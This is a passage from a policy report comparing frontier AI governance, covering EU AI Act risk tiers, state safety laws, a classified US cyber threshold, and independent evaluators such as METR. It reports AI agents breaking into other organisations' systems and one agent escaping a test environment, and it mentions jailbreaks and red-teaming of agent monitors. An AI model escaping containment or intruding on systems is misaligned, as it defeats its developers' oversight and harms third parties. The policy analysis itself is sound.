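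- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

This is the best provision in the four laws for small but capable models. A ten-person company that distils a strong open model would escape all three state laws, but the Commission could designate its model based on benchmark results. The last two criteria also cover how widely people use a model, which capability tests don't measure. But the annex contains no weights or pass marks for the criteria, so a developer can't easily predict whether the Commission will designate its model. Officials also have to notice the model before they can designate it.

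The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts that had recently held its first meeting. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert.

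The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, and add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The EU therefore already has a threshold that a public authority can update without a new law, but this threshold only determines which models have the heavier duties and sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be.

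### Risk tiers under the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are general, and the details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance another way.

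Each developer that signs the Code writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework has to cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines its own "risk tiers". The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, to refer to the model's capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then has to explain how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

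The Code contains no number for any tier. One signatory could set its top biological tier at 60% on the 200 laboratory questions in the earlier example and another at 90%, and both tiers would be measurable. The AI Office could question the second company's reasons, but it could not cite a figure in the Code that the company had exceeded.

The Code is more specific about who evaluates models and manages risk. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for evaluators and found none. They must also assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this requirement because it is the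 part of the Code's responsibility commitment that most needs clarification. The report includes a checklist for developers and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

A signatory's judgement about acceptable risk is not final, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three American states gives its officials a comparable power.

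### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The "AI Omnibus", an amending law that the EU adopted in June, postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, the National Law Review reports.

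The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that week that the requests concerned cyber security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

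Over the summer, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and questioned Anthropic about unauthorised access to three organisations, after officials found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to these cases, perhaps partly because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment.

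Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not mention in that description whether the companies had set their risk tiers at the right level. In late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### How three states define catastrophe

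California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following in that incident:

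- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable. The attack in the earlier laboratory example would kill 1,000 people, which is clearly severe enough. But a developer can't tell from the statute whether a one-in-500 chance of such an attack each year is "material", or whether one in a million is. Koessler and colleagues' proposed method for setting capability thresholds starts from a limit on risk, so a developer that wanted to use it would have to choose the probability itself.

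The cyber item is also narrow. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a power grid but supervised it throughout, the attack would probably not count, however much the model had helped. The definition also excludes everyday harms. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list.

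The laws settle part of the argument about baselines by excluding information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. To claim this exclusion, a developer can point to a textbook that explains the same laboratory step, but not to a rival's model that explains it. That should limit the gradual build-up of danger that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. A developer might still argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to an attack if attackers already have another model that is just as good.

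### California enforces the developer's own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing their approach to ten topics, including how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use third parties to assess that risk. The law sets no minimum for either, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

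A developer can also change its framework, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is material. Suppose a company has promised to release any model scoring above 60% on the laboratory questions only to vetted laboratories, and its new model scores 70%. Releasing the model to everyone would break the promise. But the company could raise its threshold to 80%, release the model the next day and publish the change within 30 days. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply, but the company would probably not have broken its framework.

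Revising the legal definitions is slower. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government, and adopt any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. The department can only send its recommendations to the legislature, whereas an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope directly, according to a California Legislature analysis.

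### What New York adds

New York briefly had a stricter law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The standard was vague, but it would have given the state some say over how much risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the ban with rules modelled on California's.

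New York's law still differs from California's. New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require summaries every three months of the risks from models that a company uses internally. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York a state office has to agree to it.

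That office, within the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules, and no California agency has such broad power to do so. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets it consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. The office could probably use its power to demand clearer thresholds, but probably not to impose its own, because the law refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". DWT also warns that the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws could threaten both states' rules.

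### What an Illinois auditor has to judge

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Legislators passed the bill in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

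Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mainly determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, release transparency reports and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to implement the rules.

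The developer's own thresholds therefore become criteria for the audit. If a company ignored its 60% limit, the auditor has found a deviation. If the auditor thinks the limit should have been 30%, the company may still have complied, and the law asks for recommendations about compliance, not about better limits. The law also does not require the auditor to test the model.

Financial audits use auditing standards, which govern how accountants gather and check evidence, and accounting standards, which define correct accounts. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how to conduct the audit. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of the accounting standards, such as an agreed way to decide whether a biological threshold is low enough. Two auditors could therefore follow the same procedure and approve companies with very different limits.

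The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer can redact it for them too. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that an audit could still show regulators a company's weaknesses and become evidence against it in court, a risk that gives companies a reason to keep their promises.

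### Few binding rules elsewhere

Most other governments have less control over thresholds than these four. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of economies, including the EU, that matter in AI but have no frontier developer in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They looked for provisions, as of July 30, 2026, on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting.

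Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Several governments had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these could act on their findings. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern what people or companies do with AI as what a system can do. Authorities would therefore usually have to wait for misuse before intervening.

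EU rules might still influence developers' behaviour in these countries, but Schwab and colleagues cite conflicting arguments. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers, so stricter EU rules need not change what it does elsewhere. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. The second argument is stronger for changes made in training than for filters, which a company can easily use in only some regions.

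### What developers write when they set their own levels

These laws depend heavily on the quality of developers' frameworks, which was poor at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

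| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice among the 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row includes setting an acceptable level of risk, which all four laws leave at least initially to developers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Governance had the highest best-practice score, so most companies could improve quickly by copying others. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

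The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and on some subjective scoring. They measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic, Google and Meta have published new frameworks since then, so the individual scores are out of date. The finding about vague language is harder to dismiss, because a law that penalises a company for breaking its framework works only if the commitments are clear enough to tell when one has been broken.

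Such a law may even reward vagueness. Suppose one company promises to stop a release if its model scores above 60%, and another promises to "consider additional safeguards as appropriate". If both models score 70% and both companies release them, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The researchers found many phrases like the second, even for decisions as important as pausing development, and found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. New York's requirement for detail and the Code's requirement for measurable tiers should discourage vague commitments if regulators reject documents that fall short.

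Clearer promises from companies might still be inconsistent with one another. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which nine of 12 company policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies with thresholds often test for them privately, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed one. A company may also have no threshold for a major risk, as Anthropic has none for cyber attacks.

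Anterola and colleagues fear that these differences will lead to a race to the bottom, in which a company with strict thresholds loses customers to one with loose thresholds and then relaxes its own. Several companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. The state laws do not require developers to match each other's protections. The Commission could push signatories of the Code towards similar tiers, but only one company at a time and without an agreed figure to hold them to.

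## What is the case for a public agency?

A public agency could prevent a race to the bottom by setting one threshold for every company. It could also design the tests, run them and act on the results. In 2026 the US government took on parts of this work for models with strong hacking skills, and critics of public control draw many of their best examples from how it did so.

### Why give the work to government?

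How much risk to accept is a choice about other people's safety. In the laboratory example, a company's shareholders gain from an unrestricted release, while the people who might die in an attack have no say in it. In a letter dated September 16, 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI 2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii questioned whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense. Some developers partly agree that the government should have a role, and Anthropic has argued that it should be able to block unsafe deployments, as Transformer's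 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes.

This is a strong argument for public control over how much risk is acceptable, but a weaker one for public control over how risk is measured. A legislature can decide that a one-in-a-million risk is too high without knowing how to build a practice network for hackers.

Officials' knowledge of weapons and attacks is a better reason for them to help design the tests. An intelligence agency may know which skills hostile groups lack, and a weapons laboratory may know which step past weapons programmes failed at. Without this information, testers may concentrate on steps that attackers already find easy. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, test advanced models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal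 oversight into frontier AI*). But testers don't all have to be civil servants to use secret information, since some outside research centres also have security-cleared staff.

A government can also compel access. ARI's coalition points out that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. When the EU AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, it could send formal requests, whereas a private tester could only have asked again. However, a legislature can also require companies to open their files to a private body, as Illinois does for auditors. The need for access is therefore partly an argument for a law requiring it, whether the tester is public or private.

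A single official measure would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one. Suppose that each of three testers has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and that their errors are independent. A developer that can try all three and use the best result has a 66% chance of getting the model cleared. If the model must pass all three tests, the chance falls to 2.7%. An agency could therefore stop developers from choosing among results without requiring a single test, which might miss the same danger in every company's models.

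### What UK AISI and CAISI do

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are public bodies that test frontier models, but neither is a regulator. AISI measures models' dangerous abilities, tries to break their safeguards and studies how agents behave. It publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to build on or criticise them. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, set a binding threshold or stop a release.

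CAISI, previously called the AI Safety Institute according to Roll Call, is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It depends on companies' cooperation. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

NIST also writes guidance on evaluation. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, advises testers on how to choose a benchmark that fits their purpose, run it and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. NIST and CAISI therefore help choose measures and run tests, but the companies still decide what level of risk is acceptable.

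### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting CISA and White House advisers. NIST has only a consulting role in the design.

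The order also called for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

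The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

This threshold improves on training compute by covering small models that are very good at hacking. But it concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could design a new pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU AI Act's public criteria. A developer can calculate whether its model has passed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it has to ask the US government whether the model is covered.

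### Eighteen days in June

The government restricted two models before the framework existed. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

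Five Democratic senators recounted the episode in an August 4 letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They write that Commerce cited a national security concern without saying what it was, and that later accounts described a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. On June 26, a set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and the company restored access to the models on July 1.

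A jailbreak alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model. Since AISI's automated technique can get past even the best-defended systems, a rule against any known bypass might remove every leading model from the market. A more useful rule would depend on how dangerous the resulting answers are, how many people can use the method and how quickly the developer can block it. The senators asked how officials distinguish isolated jailbreaks from flaws that a company can fix and from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. Restrictions based on nationality were also crude, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

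The withdrawal had drawbacks even if officials had a good reason for it. The senators worry that customers who cannot predict their access to American models will switch to Chinese ones. They report that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June 12 order, although a share price reflects investors' expectations, not how many customers switched.

### The framework stays secret

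Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House invited companies to a briefing. Semafor pointed out that if the White House did not publish the framework, companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

On September 9, a group of 28 organisations asked the president to release the AI testing framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they accepted that some parts may need to stay confidential, but asked for the standards, requirements and operational details. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and put small and open-source laboratories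 at a disadvantage. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and the right think the United States now has a licensing system. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order had actually established involuntary approval of frontier models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also described the result as licensing in practice.

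The order does not require anyone to get permission, so the argument depends on what companies expect to happen if they don't take part. Suppose a developer thinks skipping the review carries a 10% chance of an order like that of June 12, which would cost it $500 million in lost sales and trust. Skipping the review then has an expected cost of $50 million. If a 30-day delay costs less, the developer will join the voluntary framework, much as it would apply for a compulsory licence.

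The June events make this fear reasonable, but they are weaker evidence that the government now approves every frontier release. Only two interventions are public, and neither is known to have resulted from the classified benchmark. A normal licensing system would also have public criteria, decision deadlines and a right of appeal. Transformer complains that the administration has created "the worst version" of licensing, in which officials act arbitrarily and after the fact. That criticism fits the June order well, but it is hard to tell whether it also fits the framework while the framework is secret.

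### The bill that the Senate blocked

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner and Schatz had introduced the bill only five days earlier (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

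The bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would also need safety plans and would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner had proposed a milder system in July. His text defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). That wording accounts for later fine-tuning, but it could cover a great many models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the system as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing, because the NSA could only offer guidance after testing a model.

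| | Executive Order 14409 | Warner's July bill | The blocked September bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops the tests or standards | Treasury, NSA and CISA | A risk board based at NIST | A safety board in the Commerce Department |
| Access before release | Up to 30 days, voluntary | 21 days, mandatory | At least 45 days, mandatory |
| Power over the developer | None under the order | Guidance that the developer can ignore | Enforceable standards |

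Cruz said that the September bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal law that also dealt with the patchwork of state rules. He warned against legislating hastily, which was a fair concern because the bill was only five days old. He said he was working with senators from both parties on another bill about catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, the president and technology executives signed a voluntary accord that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

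### What published rules could fix

Several objections to the American process, most obviously its secrecy, would not apply to a better-designed agency. Officials have good reasons to hide test questions and details of attacks that criminals could copy. They have much less reason to hide what kind of ability makes a model covered, who decides, how long the decision takes and what happens next. An agency could publish a rule that covers any model that "completes a full network attack within 100 million tokens" and keep the test network secret. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly publishes its limits on the risk of death but not the security plans of power stations.

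The director of the NSA also has too many roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The check would take extra time, but it could find an error in a classified test without making the test public. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because outsiders cannot currently assess which organisations qualify.

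Rulemaking with public comment would provide a check on the thresholds themselves. A US agency using this procedure publishes a proposed rule and its reasons, invites comments, and responds to the important ones in the final version. A company or a safety group can then ask a court to strike down a rule that the agency has not justified. US export-control law exempts many decisions from these requirements, which helps explain how Commerce could issue its June order so abruptly. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules.

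One bill in the House of Representatives already includes this safeguard. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would have narrow powers to make rules after public comment. The bill would also define mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Elected legislators would at least consider this value judgement, but because the definition sets no numerical threshold, officials and assessors would still do most of the weighing.

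But public comment is slow. If a rule takes a year to write and time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, the first models it covers will handle tasks eight times as long as those its drafters had in mind. An agency could reduce the problem by setting the procedure through public comment and updating the numbers separately on shorter notice. It would also need emergency powers, subject to a written explanation within days and a right of appeal. In their August letter, the senators ask for much of this, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and a way to have a decision reconsidered.

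### What any agency would struggle with

Political misuse is harder to prevent, because any official who can block a model can abuse that power. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports Trahan's complaint that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. Transformer suspects that the June withdrawal was part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. In that feud, the government also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in two related actions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld the other.

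None of this proves why Commerce acted in June. The senators accept that it may have had real security concerns, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic was not the only company affected. But without public criteria, a company can't show that officials treated it worse than a rival with an equally capable model. Publishing the criteria would not stop a minister determined to treat companies unequally, but it would make the unequal treatment much easier to prove.

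Statutory independence offers more protection. A law can give an agency its own budget and its head a fixed term, and allow dismissal only for misconduct. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This would give AI regulation a high rank but little independence from the president, who can dismiss Cabinet secretaries at will. Even a fixed term may not be enough in the United States. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for cause.

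Independence also conflicts with the main argument for a public agency. If acceptable risk is a democratic choice, an official whom voters and ministers can't remove should not make that choice alone. Elected legislators should probably set the acceptable level of risk, and an independent agency should choose the tests and apply the result.

A change of government can redirect an agency even if nobody interferes in individual cases. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required frontier laboratories to share safety test results (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). Less than a year and a half later, he signed an order for government testing. CAISI is easy to redirect because a commerce secretary created it without a statute. The draft Great American AI Act would give it a statutory basis, according to the Washington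 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AISI also lacks a statutory basis, and in 2025 British ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its focus.

A statute would make such changes slower and more public, but Congress has not passed one. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from the Office of Senator Angus King. Neither that bill nor the 2025 plan for testing by the Energy Department became law.

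Hiring is an obstacle for any public agency. Most US federal staff earn no more than about $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers, and security clearances can take months. Yet AISI's practice networks and safeguard tests show that a ministry can attract people capable of this work. Special pay scales and secondments would help, but researchers on loan from an AI company, or hoping to join one, might hesitate to criticise it.

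Industry can also capture an agency through voluntary access, because a company that dislikes a critical report can make the next test harder to arrange. AISI still published a detailed account of Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, so this dependence does not always silence an agency. Mandatory access would remove much of the companies' leverage. But developers would still know more about their models than the agency does, and large ones could afford to answer every consultation. The agency would therefore also need its own computing budget and rules on when staff may move to companies they have tested.

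## What is the case for independent bodies?

Organisations outside government can avoid some of the problems that public agencies have with pay, hiring and ministers. It is less clear whether they can hold an AI company to account. The best evidence so far comes from METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon metric, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records in 2026.

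### Five kinds of organisation

| Kind | Example | Main work | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluator | METR | Invents tests and investigates developers' models | Donations |
| Standards organisation | ISO | Publishes agreed definitions and procedures | Members' fees and sales of standards |
| Benchmark consortium | MLCommons | Maintains a shared test and its scoring | Member organisations, including AI companies |
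| Accredited audit firm | Schellman | Checks a company's controls against set criteria | Fees from the companies it assesses |
| Industry group | Frontier Model Forum | Writes guidance and shares good practice | Member companies |

The Frontier Model Forum is not independent in the sense used here, because its members control it. MLCommons is a mixed case, since its members include both AI developers and academics. ISO writes standards, but other bodies certify that companies meet them. Research evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, come closest to independent testers.

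### What they can do better than an agency

A few small groups hold much of the expertise in testing AI agents. METR developed an early version of the idea behind safety frameworks, and says many developers have since adopted policies built on it. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A non-profit can hire such people without being bound by civil-service pay scales.

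Independent bodies can also work faster. METR published its findings on Anthropic a week after finishing its work there, whereas an agency might need a year to write a rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to agencies, because METR's report isn't binding and so needs no public consultation.

In the United States, the argument that independent bodies are further from party politics has grown stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by agencies. One case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom Trump dismissed in 2025. A president can't dismiss the head of an independent evaluator such as METR, although a government could still pressure the organization by refusing it contracts or security clearances.

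Private bodies can work across borders more easily than national regulators. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute, advises the European AI Office and belongs to a NIST consortium. But the companies it has assessed are all American, so its record doesn't show that a private body could get access to a Chinese laboratory.

Having several evaluators also allows competition between methods. If an agency adopts one official test, a flaw in it affects the results for every model. Evaluators who use different methods can expose each other's mistakes if they all publish. Competition for clients is less healthy, since a developer can hire the most lenient firm.

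### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

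*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. METR could therefore put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which avoids the distortion from measuring progress by release dates. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

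Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks are easier to grade than open-ended work.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
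| The same index with other analytical choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 is lower either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It also guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers this very uncertain.

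These figures matter for Anthropic's own threshold, which applies if automated research plausibly brings two years' progress in one. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple calculation shows that AI alone raises the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Using the top of the interval, 2.8, gives about 2.4. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on how likely a doubling must be to count as "plausible". Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

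METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the unredacted report that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it called a higher figure plausible. Using data in that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

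METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have made that criticism, which is the strongest argument in this episode for giving independent evaluators access.

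### Evidence that readers can't see

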